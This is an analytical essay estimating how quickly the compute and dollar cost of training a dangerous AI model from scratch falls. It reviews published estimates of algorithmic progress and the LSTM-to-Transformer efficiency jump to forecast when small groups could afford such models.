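# Sudden jumps and smooth decline in the cost of training a dangerous AI model from scratch

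## What is being measured: the cost of reaching a fixed capability

Developers train a large AI model by adjusting billions of numbers, the model's weights, in a long computation on specialised chips. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*, estimated that the cost of hardware and energy for the final training run of the most advanced models has grown by a factor of 2.4 per year since 2016. The cost of matching an existing result, however, falls over time. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, report that training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Training OpenAI's language model GPT-3 took at least $4.6 million of rented computing in 2020, and two years later the company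 Mosaic claimed the same performance for a tenth of the price.

Falling training costs matter for misuse because they could put a dangerous model within a small group's budget. The target model is one that could do serious harm, say by guiding a novice through making a biological weapon, but is very expensive to train today. The affordability date is when the cost of training it falls to a given group's budget. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues observed in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that many forecasts assume training efficiency improves along a smooth exponential. On that assumption, the cost falls by about the same factor every year, and the affordability date can be extrapolated. But a single discovery might suddenly cut the cost severalfold, and the date could then arrive years early. How likely that is depends on which part of the cost a discovery can change.

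### Dollars and operations

The cost of a training run is a quotient:

cost in dollars = training compute ÷ operations bought per dollar

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in the training run, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Pilz and colleagues write the same relation starting from the money spent. An investment of *i* dollars buys *b* = *f*ₕ(*i*) operations, where *f*ₕ represents the price performance of hardware. Those operations yield a model of performance *p* = *f*ₐ(*b*), where *f*ₐ represents the efficiency of the algorithms. Solving for the *i* needed to reach a fixed *p* gives the quotient above.

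Cheaper and faster chips raise the number of operations per dollar. A new architecture (the structure of the network) or a new training recipe (the data, the optimizer, the ratio of data to model size and the stages of training) lowers the number of operations needed. Most candidates for a sudden fall in cost are changes of this second kind. Hardware progress can also be uneven. Pilz and colleagues note that chips with support for less precise number formats brought gains of up to a factor of ten on top of the usual improvement.

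Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, calculate how many operations a dollar buys by multiplying a chip's peak speed by the fraction of that speed the run achieves, multiplying by 3,600 seconds, and dividing by the hourly rent. For Nvidia's H800 chip, they use a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a utilization of 15% to 35% for the main stage of training, and a rent of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. At 25% and $2.00, a dollar buys about 4.5 × 10¹⁷ operations, so a run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $22 million. The same run costs $12 million at the favourable ends of both ranges and $56 million at the unfavourable ends. Accounting conventions add to the spread, because Cottier and colleagues got figures about twice as high when they priced runs at cloud rents instead of spreading the hardware's purchase price over its life. Published training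 costs can therefore differ severalfold even when the training method is the same.

### The final run and the whole project

These sums cover only the final run, which produces the weights that a developer releases. They leave out earlier trial runs at smaller scale, failed runs, the generation of training data and models that are never released. Denain and Wu, of the research institute Epoch AI, estimated the final runs' share of spending at three companies. Final runs accounted for 9.6% of the roughly $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research and development compute in 2024. At two much smaller Chinese developers, whose stock-exchange filings disclose their spending, the shares were 22.6% of $141 million (MiniMax) and 12.3% of $216 million (Z.ai). The final run can also shrink while the whole project grows. Epoch AI argued that OpenAI's GPT-5 used less compute in its final run than the earlier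 GPT-4.5, but probably more over its whole development.

Compute is only part of the cost of developing a model. In the four projects that Cottier and colleagues examined in detail, among them GPT-3 and GPT-4, staff made up 29–49% of development cost, hardware 47–67% and energy the small remainder. A better algorithm therefore cuts the total budget by a smaller proportion than it cuts compute. If hardware and energy account for 60% of a project's cost and an innovation cuts all of its compute by a factor of three, the project still costs 60% of what it did before. Spending on data has also become large, and cheaper training does not reduce it.

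The cost of the final run alone is too low a figure for a forecast about a small group, because somebody has to get the recipe working. The leader's whole budget is probably too high, because a follower can learn from publications and rumours which ideas succeed and skip many of the experiments. Denain and Wu looked for signs of this saving and found only weak ones. MiniMax's higher share of spending on final runs fits the idea, but Z.ai's share does not. Without its family of video models, MiniMax's share drops to about 12%, although Denain and Wu regard that as a lower bound. MiniMax is also a problematic example of cheap imitation, because Anthropic has accused it of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from the Claude models to train on them.

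### Why training from scratch is a separate route

A group that wants a dangerous model has alternatives to training one from random starting weights. It can download released weights, steal unreleased ones, train its own model on the outputs of a stronger one (distillation), or try to use a model that a company hosts. All of these cost less than training from scratch, often much less. Pilz and colleagues point out that releasing a model's weights lets others bypass the investment barrier entirely, and that this cannot be undone. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) tentatively estimates that distillation cuts the compute needed several-fold across a broad set of capabilities, and by more for narrow ones.

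These routes all depend on somebody else's model, and its owner can try to block them. *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic's systems blocked a request for help with a grant application on making the chikungunya virus more transmissible. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its model GPT-6 Astra lists encryption of checkpoints, the saved copies of the weights, among its security measures. A group that trains from scratch has no such owner to get past. It needs chips, data and know-how, and the know-how may be public. Somebody who reads about a new architecture and builds a model with it is still training from scratch. The affordability date therefore matters even though cheaper routes exist, because from then on refusing users and guarding weights are no longer enough.

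The boundary is harder to draw in practice than in the definition. Denain and Wu mention that a Z.ai model often identifies itself as Claude, which might come from deliberate distillation or just from AI-written text on the public web. Any group that gathers web text today will pick up some AI-written text. Price falls among commercial models may also include savings from distillation, which aren't available to someone who starts with no other model.

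### The compute-equivalent gain

One way to compare two training methods is by how much compute each needs to reach the same performance. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) named the ratio between the two amounts the compute-equivalent gain. They devised it for improvements added after training, but it can also be used to compare training methods. Researchers train a model with the new method, measure its performance, and estimate how much compute the old method would need to match it. The gain is that estimate divided by the compute the new method used.

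Gundlach and colleagues made the ratio a function of compute. If the old method reaches some performance with compute *C*, the new method reaches it with *C*/*f*(*C*), where *f*(*C*) is the gain. For example, if the old method needs 10²⁵ FLOP for the target model and *f*(10²⁵) = 4, the new method needs 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At the mid-range prices above, the final run then costs $5.6 million instead of $22 million.

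Writing the gain as a function of *C* allows it to change with training compute. A scale-invariant gain is the same at every level of compute, while a scale-dependent gain grows or shrinks as compute increases. The invented figures below start from the same threefold gain, which stays constant in one case and doubles with every hundredfold rise in compute in the other.

| FLOP needed by the old method | FLOP needed after a scale-invariant gain | FLOP needed after a scale-dependent gain |
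|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 3.3 × 10¹⁹ (3x) | 3.3 × 10¹⁹ (3x) |
| 10²² | 3.3 × 10²¹ (3x) | 1.7 × 10²¹ (6x) |
| 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²³ (3x) | 8.3 × 10²² (12x) |

An experimenter who tested both innovations only at 10²⁰ FLOP could not tell them apart.

A language model's loss, its error in predicting the next piece of text, falls towards a floor as compute grows. Over the range that Gundlach and colleagues tested, the distance to the floor follows a power law, *A* × *C*^(−*α*). Setting the losses of two methods equal and solving for the compute gives a gain proportional to *C*^(1 − *α*ₒₗₔ/*α*ₙₑ𝓌). The gain is therefore constant if the exponents are equal. If the new method has the larger exponent, the gain keeps growing with compute for as long as the power laws hold.

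Gundlach and colleagues found both patterns in small models. Adam and SGD are optimizers, rules for adjusting a model's weights during training. A Transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, needed 1.67 times more compute with SGD than with a variant of Adam, and the exponents hardly differed. By contrast, the gain from switching from the LSTM, an older architecture, to the Transformer was 7.9x at a lenient loss threshold and 29x at a stricter one.

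Gains from separate improvements do not simply multiply. Tests of four Transformer improvements, each on its own, implied that together they would reduce compute by a factor of 3.55, but Gundlach and colleagues measured 1.33 for the whole set. The gain also depends on which old method is used for comparison. They considered a series of ever larger Transformers, all with an added feature that gives a constant 2x gain. The gain of successive models grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at 2x when measured against Transformers without the feature. If the old method cannot reach the required performance with any amount of compute, there is no finite gain.

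A gain measured on loss is also only a proxy for a fall in the cost of reaching a dangerous capability, because two models with equal loss may not be equally useful to somebody building a weapon. Pilz and colleagues distinguish "performance", a hard metric such as loss, from "capabilities", the problems a model can solve in the real world. They warn that capabilities may appear abruptly while performance improves continuously.

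### When a gain counts as a jump

For the affordability date, a jump is a single innovation whose adoption cuts the compute needed by more than the trend would in a year. The trend is catch-up progress, the yearly fall in the compute needed to match a capability that some model has already reached. Whether a gain is a jump therefore depends on the trend as well as the gain's size. A 3x gain is a jump if the trend is 2x a year, because it delivers about nineteen months of progress at once, but not if the trend is 10x a year, when it delivers less than six months. Both rates are plausible, since a best guess in Epoch AI's Gradient Updates newsletter is 10x a year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x.

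Whether an innovation counts as a jump also depends on the scale of training. With a trend of 5x a year, the scale-dependent innovation in the table is unremarkable at 10²⁰ FLOP but a jump at 10²⁴ FLOP. A small group and a large developer might therefore adopt the same method on the same day, and only the large developer would see a jump.

A forecaster who takes the average trend in cost and then adds a sudden drop of the usual size counts that drop twice, because analysts estimate the trend from past models, which already include the large innovations of their time. An average decline of 3x a year is compatible with a steady 3x every year, but also with several years of little change and one very large drop.

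### Which model is the target?

Developers report when a particular model reaches a threshold of dangerous capability, which helps specify the target model left undefined so far. In the system card for GPT-6 Astra, the safety document published with the model, OpenAI (2026) classed it as the company's first at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model meets that level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems without human intervention, or if it can plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. Anthropic uses different thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, the company treats the model as having "CB-1" capabilities, which concern existing weapons, but not "CB-2" capabilities, which concern novel ones.

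These thresholds imply different targets. A forecaster worried about known pathogens would look to models in the CB-1 class, which according to Anthropic also includes the later Claude Sonnet 5.5. A forecaster worried about novel agents may have no existing model to use. That judgment is uncertain, because the CB-2 finding for Claude Mythos 5.1 rests mostly on the model's failures of judgement and ideation in tests run by people, as MCNAIR observed in an outside review. A flagship model that crosses a threshold also doesn't establish the minimum compute needed, since a smaller model trained for the harmful use might cross it too. *Silicon meets DNA*, in the Hindustan Times, describes how a fairly light model fine-tuned on genomic or structural data can design new viruses that infect bacteria. Designing such viruses falls short of making a weapon, and fine-tuning starts from existing weights,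 but the example is evidence against assuming that the target must be a giant general-purpose model.

Training compute is the first term in the cost identity, and no public estimate of it seems to exist even for the named models, GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Epoch AI's counts of large models include only those whose compute outsiders can estimate. The first of these above 10²⁶ FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025. At the mid-range prices used earlier, 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $225 million and 10²⁷ FLOP about $2.2 billion, so a tenfold error in the target model's estimated compute changes the starting cost as much as a very large innovation would.

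Not knowing how much compute the target takes makes a forecast less reliable when efficiency gains depend on scale. A scale-invariant 3x gain cuts the required compute by two thirds whether the target takes 10²⁵ or 10²⁷ FLOP, and on a given trend it makes training affordable the same number of months earlier. If the gain is scale-dependent, the target's unknown compute leaves both the starting cost and the size of the gain uncertain.

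## Where the smooth decline comes from

Forecasting the affordability date requires an estimate of the rate of catch-up progress. Nobody can observe that rate directly, because developers do not retrain an old model every year to measure how much compute it now takes. Researchers instead infer the rate from models that different teams built in different years for their own purposes. In a 2026 survey for Epoch AI, Anson Ho found that the error bars on the published estimates run from about 1.1x to 300x a year.

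### A scaling law with a time term

The best-known estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected language models from around 200 papers and evaluated another 25 models themselves. They needed each model's test score, publication date, number of parameters (the adjustable weights) and training dataset size, which they had for 231 models from 2012 to 2023. The score is the loss on one of three long-used collections of English text, two from Wikipedia and the third called Penn Treebank.

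They began with a scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues had published in 2022:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^*α* + *B*/*D*^*β*

Here *L* is the loss, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the amount of training text. *E* is the floor below which the loss cannot fall, and *A*, *B*, *α* and *β* are constants. A larger model or more text lowers the loss, with diminishing returns.

To bring in progress over time, Ho and colleagues replaced *N* and *D* with "effective" quantities that grow with the publication date *Y*, counted from a reference year *Y*₀:

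effective *N* = *N* × e^(*n*(*Y* − *Y*₀))

effective *D* = *D* × e^(*d*(*Y* − *Y*₀))

A model from 2020 thus counts as larger than a model from 2015 with the same number of parameters, and its training text counts for more. The rates *n* and *d* specify how much more, and were estimated by fitting the whole equation to the data.

Training compute is roughly 6*ND*, so the two rates add, and the compute needed for a given loss halves every ln 2/(*n* + *d*) years. With the constants in the March 2024 version of the paper, *n* is about 0.06 a year and *d* is about 0.90, so the required compute halves every 0.72 years, or 8.7 months. The paper's median estimate was 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. On these numbers, almost all the progress comes from better use of data, but neither rate is statistically significant by itself. Anson Ho later reported in the Epoch AI survey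 that small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes shift most of the gain to parameters, while the combined rate is much more stable.

Ho and colleagues revised the numbers in their version for the NeurIPS conference later that year. Their preferred equation gave a halving time of 6.1 months, and the median across all the variants they compared was 7.5 months. In the abstract, they give a halving time of about 8 months, with a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months. Halving every eight months is a fall of 2.8x a year, which later authors round to 3x. The interval corresponds to a fall of 1.5x to 64x a year.

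### Smoothness as an assumption

Ho and colleagues fitted an equation that assumes exponential progress. The rates *n* and *d* are constant over time, so the fit can show how fast progress was but not whether it was uneven.

Suppose the only improvement in ten years was one innovation, halfway through, that cut the compute needed a thousandfold. A straight line fitted to evenly spaced observations of the logarithm of required compute would show a decline of 2.8x a year, the same rate as halving every eight months.

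Ho and colleagues tested whether the pace of progress had changed by letting the rate differ before and after the start of a chosen year, for each year from 2016 to 2020. The difference was pronounced for 2017, when the Transformer appeared, and mostly small for the other years. They did not regard this as strong evidence of a drastic speed-up, and they warned that the test was too weak to rule out smaller effects. The test is also poorly suited to detecting jumps, because a jump lowers the required compute once, and progress may then continue at the same rate as before.

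The same data show a jump when the equation allows for one. Ho and colleagues added a factor that applies only to Transformers and estimated a compute-equivalent gain of 9.6x (90% interval 4.3x to 34.5x), which they equate to nearly two years of average progress. The smooth trend of 3x a year therefore includes at least one jump. They could measure this one because they knew which innovation to test for, but they caution that their approach does not give reliable figures for individual innovations in general.

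They also tried equations in which the exponents *α* and *β* change over time, which is one way for gains to depend on scale. These equations predicted the performance of models outside the fitted data almost as well as the preferred equation. The data therefore don't show whether the gains depended on scale.

Slow adoption makes the record even smoother, because a new architecture enters the dataset one paper at a time. The dataset contains 103 Transformers and 127 other models, mostly recurrent networks such as the LSTM. Steady growth in training budgets may also smooth the record when gains depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues argue that much of the measured progress may come from this growth, about 4.1x a year for notable models, rather than from a steady supply of new ideas.

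### The 22,000x total

Gundlach and colleagues report that Ho and colleagues found a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. This does not match the eight-month halving, which would give a gain of about 93,000-fold over those eleven years (16.5 halvings).

The explanation is mostly in the dates. Ho and colleagues give the 22,000x for 2014 to 2023, starting in 2014 because the earliest model in their dataset with known training compute dates from that year. At their median halving time of 7.5 months, nine years contain 14.4 halvings, or about 21,600x. Spreading the same total over eleven years gives a decline of 2.5x a year instead of 3.0x. Rounding also matters, since a halving time of exactly eight months gives only 11,600x over nine years. The March version reports the 22,000x with a median of 7.8 months, which gives about 14,700x, so its total does not follow from its published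 rate even with the right dates.

Nobody has observed a saving of this size. Ho and colleagues call the total a naive extrapolation and note that their dataset contains no gain of even 10,000x. Compounding also magnifies the uncertainty. Over nine years, their interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months gives a saving anywhere from about 190x to 17 million x. A small group would need a very small model with all the modern improvements to match a much larger one, and Ho and colleagues say they have no compelling evidence that it could.

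### The cheapest model at a fixed score

Other researchers choose a level of capability, find the models that reached it with less and less training compute, and fit a line to the logarithm of compute against release date. This method, which Anson Ho calls the "lines on a graph" approach, doesn't require a scaling law.

Ho and colleagues checked their main result by estimating how quickly the compute needed to match a reference model's loss fell. In the conference version, the compute needed to match Megatron-LM, an early large Transformer, halved every 11.7 months, a decline of only 2.0x a year. For ALiBi, a later model, it halved every 16.6 months, or 1.7x a year. They put little weight on these estimates because the result depends on the reference model and because few later models have both a comparable loss and a known training compute.

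A jump could appear on such a graph as a sudden drop, but a sudden drop need not come from an innovation. The record of the cheapest model so far always falls in steps, because it changes only when somebody releases a new model. In an example from the Epoch AI survey, OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used around five times less compute. At that pace, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million, in a year. Ho doubts that the gap reflects real progress, and one developer may have been less efficient all along.

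The highest estimates come from lines of this kind. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), examined models from 2023 to 2025. Scher took compute estimates from Epoch AI and scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of several benchmarks, and fitted a separate line for each level of the index. The median slope was 16x a year, and an average with subjective weights for the different levels was about 60x. The ends of the range "16x to 60x" are therefore two averages of the same lines, not the bounds of a confidence interval. The slopes vary widely, and one line falls by 30,000x a year. Scher expected 20x for the next year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 200x.

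Scher asked how quickly other developers catch up by any means available to them, so the estimate includes distilled models and gains from post-training, the stages that follow a model's initial training on text.

### One scale for many benchmarks

Models often reach the top of a benchmark's scale within a year or two, which makes long comparisons difficult. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 38 benchmarks into one scale, using 1,324 scores from 179 models. It gives each model a single capability value *C* and each benchmark a difficulty. A model's expected score rises along an S-shaped curve as its capability increases relative to the benchmark's difficulty. This stage does not use dates or training compute, so it does not force capability to rise smoothly.

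The authors then separated the effect of compute from the effect of better methods:

*C* = *k* × ln *F* + *b*

*F* is training compute, *k* is the increase in capability that more compute brings, and *b* is the quality of the algorithms and data. The estimate of *k* comes from comparing models of different sizes within each of three Meta families (LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1). Models in a family share a training recipe, so differences in their capability should come from compute. The average *k* was 0.168. *b* rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models of their time, excluding distilled ones. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

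The weak point is *k*, which is estimated from only twelve models. Using the value from LLaMA 2 alone gives a yearly fall of 4x, and using the value from LLaMA 3.1 alone gives 20x. Estimates across the model families range from 1x to 50x. For the models with the highest *b* at each date, whether or not they were the most capable, the estimated rate is about 9x, with a range of 3x to 40x.

Each model has its own *b*, so a jump could appear as a sudden rise in *b*. But the authors fitted a straight line through those values to get a yearly rate. They also held *k* constant, although a scale-dependent innovation would change it, and they acknowledge that they had too little data to test this.

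They did search for sudden accelerations in capability itself. They found a break in April 2024, when growth rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year, just short of the doubling they had set as their threshold. This is weak evidence for a jump in efficiency, because faster growth in compute would also raise capability. The search also gave false alarms 38% of the time on average when they ran it on simulated data without any acceleration.

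### Differences between laboratories

In the equation with the time term, efficiency depends only on the date, as if all laboratories had equally good methods at any given time. Whitfill (2025) argued in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that this can bias the estimate of progress in either direction. Laboratories decide how much compute and data to use after seeing how well their methods work, for instance in small trials. If the laboratories with the best methods also use the most data, the fit attributes part of their success to the data and underestimates progress over time. If good methods instead let a laboratory use less data, the fit underestimates the value of data and overestimates progress over time.

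Whitfill found some evidence that the 2024 estimate of the rate of progress is too high. In experiments that keep the methods fixed, the exponent *β* for data is about 0.37, whereas Ho and colleagues obtained about 0.04 from the historical models. The estimate has *β* in its denominator, so an exponent nine times too small makes the rate about nine times too high. Dividing the rate by nine turns an eight-month halving time into a six-year one, a decline of only 1.1x a year.

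Whitfill offers this only as a first pass, because the experiments and the historical data may differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues had attributed the discrepancy to the range of compute in their dataset. In a simulation with the same dates and dataset sizes, Whitfill set the true rate of progress at 45% a year. The fitted rate was 16.5% when the correlation between a laboratory's dataset size and the quality of its methods was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. The exact figures depend on how much the simulated laboratories differ.

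The objection applies to nearly every estimate from historical models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* avoids part of the problem by comparing models within one family. Experiments in which researchers assign the methods and the compute avoid it entirely.

### Which rate applies to training from scratch?

Anson Ho, who worked on both papers, agreed that Whitfill's objection was potentially devastating for the earlier one. The Epoch AI survey still gives the best guess of 10x a year mentioned earlier, which is meant to cover all training compute, including post-training. Ho's main reason for this guess is that different methods all point to a fall of several times a year. Ho also derives a lower but compatible figure of 2x to 5x a year from one direct comparison. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but scores much better on MMLU, a test of multiple-choice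 exam questions.

Several of the estimates draw on the same records of training compute, so their agreement is less reassuring than it seems. Ho also points out that at the guessed rate of 10x a year, DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, but their algorithms do not look different enough for that. Better data, including distillation, may account for much of the difference.

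Some of these rates include gains from distillation, which a group training from scratch can't use. Researchers usually count only the compute used to train the distilled model itself, and leave out the compute used to train the stronger model it learned from. Scher's figures therefore overstate how fast the cost of training from scratch falls, and the 10x guess probably does too, since Ho counts distillation as part of progress. The overstatement can be large over a short period. For example, a decline of 16x a year is 256x over the two years of Scher's data. If distillation contributed a factor of five, the decline without it would be about 51x, or about 7x a year.

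The estimates of 3x and 6x fit training from scratch better. The 3x figure covers only pre-training up to 2023, so it is probably too low for a recipe that includes modern post-training. The 6x figure includes some post-training gains and excludes the distilled models that outsiders can identify. Neither is precise, and if Whitfill's objection is right, the true rate could be well below both.

The compute needed falls a hundredfold in 4.2 years if the rate of decline is 3x a year, in 2.6 years at 6x and in 1.5 years at 20x. The choice of rate also affects which innovations count as jumps, because the Transformer's 9.6x gain exceeds a year of decline at 3x or 6x but not at 20x.

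| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Period | Held fixed | Could the method reveal a jump? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, scaling law with a time term | 3x (1.5x to 64x) | 2012–2023 | Loss on Wikipedia text and Penn Treebank; pre-training only | Only with a separate term for the innovation, as for the Transformer |
| Ho and colleagues, lines on a graph | 1.7x to 2.0x | 2019–2023 | Loss close to that of a reference model | In principle, but with too few models |
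| Whitfill, first-pass correction of the 3x | About 1.1x | 2012–2023 | The same loss | No |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, most capable models | 6x (1x to 50x) | Up to 2025 | Capability on a combined scale, without distilled models | Partly: each model has its own *b*, but the rate comes from a straight line |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, models with the best methods | 9x (3x to 40x) | Up to 2025 | Capability on the same scale, without distilled models | Partly, for the same reason |
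| MIRI (Scher), lines on a graph | 16x to 60x | 2023–2025 | Level on a composite index, with distilled models and post-training gains | In principle, but a step may only reflect an inefficient earlier model |
| Epoch AI (Anson Ho), best guess | 10x (2x to 50x) | As of early 2026 | Capability in general, counting all training compute | No, it is a judgement about the average |

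## From LSTM to Transformer: the largest architectural jump on record

The historical record contains one clear jump, the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, but it doesn't reveal whether the size of that jump depended on scale. To find out, Gundlach and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) trained both architectures at a range of sizes, in a study posted in November 2025 and since revised. Extrapolating to 2023 training budgets, they estimate a gain of hundreds of times.

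### What changed in 2017

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and learns to predict the next one. An LSTM (long short-term memory) network processes the tokens one at a time and carries a memory, a fixed-length list of numbers, from each token to the next. At every step, controls called gates determine how much of each number to erase, how much new information to write and how much to pass on to the rest of the network. The gates allow the LSTM to keep a detail over many steps, such as whether the subject of a sentence was plural.

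Everything the model retains from a long passage has to fit into that fixed memory. The steps also have to run in order, because step 1,000 needs the result of step 999. A chip that can do thousands of operations at once is therefore idle much of the time.

Vaswani and colleagues at Google introduced the Transformer in 2017. It replaces the LSTM's running memory with self-attention. For each token, the model computes a weight for every earlier token and gathers information from them in proportion to the weights, so it has direct access to a word 500 tokens back. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) explains that a recurrent network such as an LSTM needs more successive steps for longer texts, whereas self-attention needs a constant number. Training can therefore process all the tokens of a passage simultaneously. However, the number of comparisons grows with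 the square of the passage's length. A passage of 1,000 tokens has about half a million pairs, and a passage of 2,000 tokens has about two million.

Processing tokens in parallel lets chips run closer to their peak speed, so each dollar buys more operations, but training still takes the same number of operations. The compute-equivalent gain counts only operations, so the switch to the Transformer probably cut the dollar cost of training by a larger factor than this gain. Ho and colleagues similarly say that their estimate may be too low if the Transformer also made it easier to use large amounts of compute.

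It is less certain why the Transformer's advantage in operations grows with model size. A plausible explanation is that small models mostly fail at short-range patterns, such as which word tends to follow the last two, and a fixed memory is enough for those. Larger models have already learned these patterns, and their remaining errors depend more on distant text, which an LSTM has had to compress. Sanderson and colleagues add that the overhead of attention outweighs its benefit in a small model. Little theory exists to settle the matter, since Gundlach and colleagues report that most theoretical work traces the exponent of a scaling law to the training data and not to the architecture.

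### The experiments

Gundlach and colleagues first measured the effect of many smaller changes to training and architecture. They swapped one component at a time in a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters for an alternative, and compared the compute each variant needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that all the variants could reach.

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Rescaling the signals before each layer instead of after it | 1.87x |
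| The optimizer AdamW instead of SGD | 1.67x |
| A newer way of marking the order of tokens (rotary instead of sinusoidal encoding) | 1.44x |
| A newer activation function, the curve applied to signals inside the network (SwiGLU instead of GeLU) | 1.17x |
| A simpler formula for the rescaling (RMSNorm instead of layer normalization) | 1.09x |
| A different schedule for the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the weights | Under 1.05x |

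None of these would count as a jump on a trend of 3x a year, and the gains shrink when improvements are combined. A set of four together gave 1.33x. Published estimates for single components also vary. For the rotary encoding, Sanderson and colleagues measured 1.7x, while an earlier test by Biderman and colleagues found 1.1x to 1.3x. Papers that introduce an improvement tend to report larger gains than later papers that test it alongside others.

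To compare the architectures, the MIT team trained LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million parameters and Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million. All the models trained on the same collection of web text, with 40 tokens per parameter. The best learning rate depends on architecture and size, so the team tried eight rates at each of eleven sizes in short runs and fitted a curve to the best ones. They then fitted a power law, *A* × *C*^(−*α*), to the reducible loss, which is a model's loss minus a floor they set at 1.9.

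| Architecture | *A* | *α* |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM with one layer | 39.7 | 0.067 |
| Transformer in the style of 2017 | 74.9 | 0.089 |
| Modern Transformer | 86.2 | 0.093 |

The exponents of the two Transformers are nearly equal, so the improvements made since 2017 save about the same proportion of compute at every scale tested. The LSTM's exponent is clearly smaller, so ten times as much compute reduces its distance to the floor by 14%, compared with 19% for the modern Transformer.

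The 7.9x gain mentioned earlier is for the modern Transformer over the LSTM at a loss of 5.3, which the Transformer reaches with about 10¹⁵ FLOP. At the stricter threshold, the gain was 29x. Extending the fitted lines past that threshold gives a gain of about 77x at 2017 compute budgets and 352x at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the budget that Gundlach and colleagues use for 2023. The 352x figure is for an older-style Transformer, trained with the ratio of data to model size that developers then thought best.

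The 7.9x includes improvements since 2017, so it overstates the effect of the switch alone. It also depends on the method of comparison. When the team compared individual training curves instead of fitted lines, the modern Transformer's gain was 5.9x over the LSTM and 2.7x over the 2017-style Transformer. Dividing the first figure by the second leaves only about 2.2x for the change of architecture at that scale. The case for a very large jump therefore depends almost entirely on the difference in exponents, and hardly at all on the gap at small scale.

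### Deriving the gain from two power laws

Suppose the old method's reducible loss is *a* × *C*^(−*α*) and the new method's is *b* × *C*^(−*β*). With compute *C*, the old method reaches some loss. The new method reaches the same loss with a different amount of compute, *C*′, for which

*b* × *C*′^(−*β*) = *a* × *C*^(−*α*)

Solving for *C*′ gives

*C*′ = (*b*/*a*)^(1/*β*) × *C*^(*α*/*β*)

The gain is the old method's compute divided by the new method's, *C*/*C*′:

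*f*(*C*) = (*a*/*b*)^(1/*β*) × *C*^(1 − *α*/*β*)

With the fitted constants for the LSTM and the modern Transformer, the gain *f*(*C*) is about 0.00024 × *C*^0.28, so every tenfold rise in compute multiplies it by 1.9. The gain is about 4x when the LSTM takes 10¹⁵ FLOP, 14x at 10¹⁷ and 340x at 10²². The two lines cross at about 10¹³ FLOP, and by the formula the LSTM needs less compute below that point. That agrees with a study of acoustic models by Droppo and Elibol (2021), which Sanderson and colleagues cite for the finding that LSTMs are more efficient at small scales.

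In this formula *C* is the compute that the old method needs. The published 77x and 352x appear to start from the Transformer's budget instead, and to give how many times more compute an LSTM would need. Solving the same equation for the old method's compute gives (*a*/*b*)^(1/*α*) × *C*^(*β*/*α* − 1), where *C* is now the Transformer's budget. For the 2017-style Transformer at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP the result is about 1,400. The team estimates that the mistaken ratio of data to model size raised the compute needed at that budget by a factor of 3.7. Dividing by that factor leaves about 380, which is close to 352 given that the constants are rounded.

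The difference matters for a forecast. If a target model would take 1.3 × 10²² FLOP as an LSTM, it would take 3.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP as a modern Transformer, so *f*(*C*) is about 365x. The 365x resembles the published 352x only by coincidence. If the modern Transformer takes 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, an LSTM would need about 3,600 times as much to match it. A forecaster who knows how much compute an old method takes and wants to estimate how much a new one would take should use *f*(*C*).

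### One switch that looks like steady progress

Developers switched to Transformers once, but the efficiency gain over LSTMs kept growing because training budgets did. The gain rose from about 77x at 2017 budgets to 352x at 2023 budgets, or 29% a year for six years, without any further invention. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) describes how an analyst who compares each new model with an LSTM sees efficiency rise every year and wrongly infers a stream of new algorithms, when much of the rise comes from using one algorithm at larger scale.

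In general, if budgets grow by a factor of *r* each year, the gain over the old method grows by a factor of *r*^(*β*/*α* − 1) each year. With the constants for the modern Transformer and budgets growing 4.1x a year, the gain grows about 1.7x a year, close to the 63% a year that Gundlach and colleagues measured against LSTMs. Their rate against dense Transformers, which use the whole network for every token, is zero because they assume a constant twofold saving from mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token.

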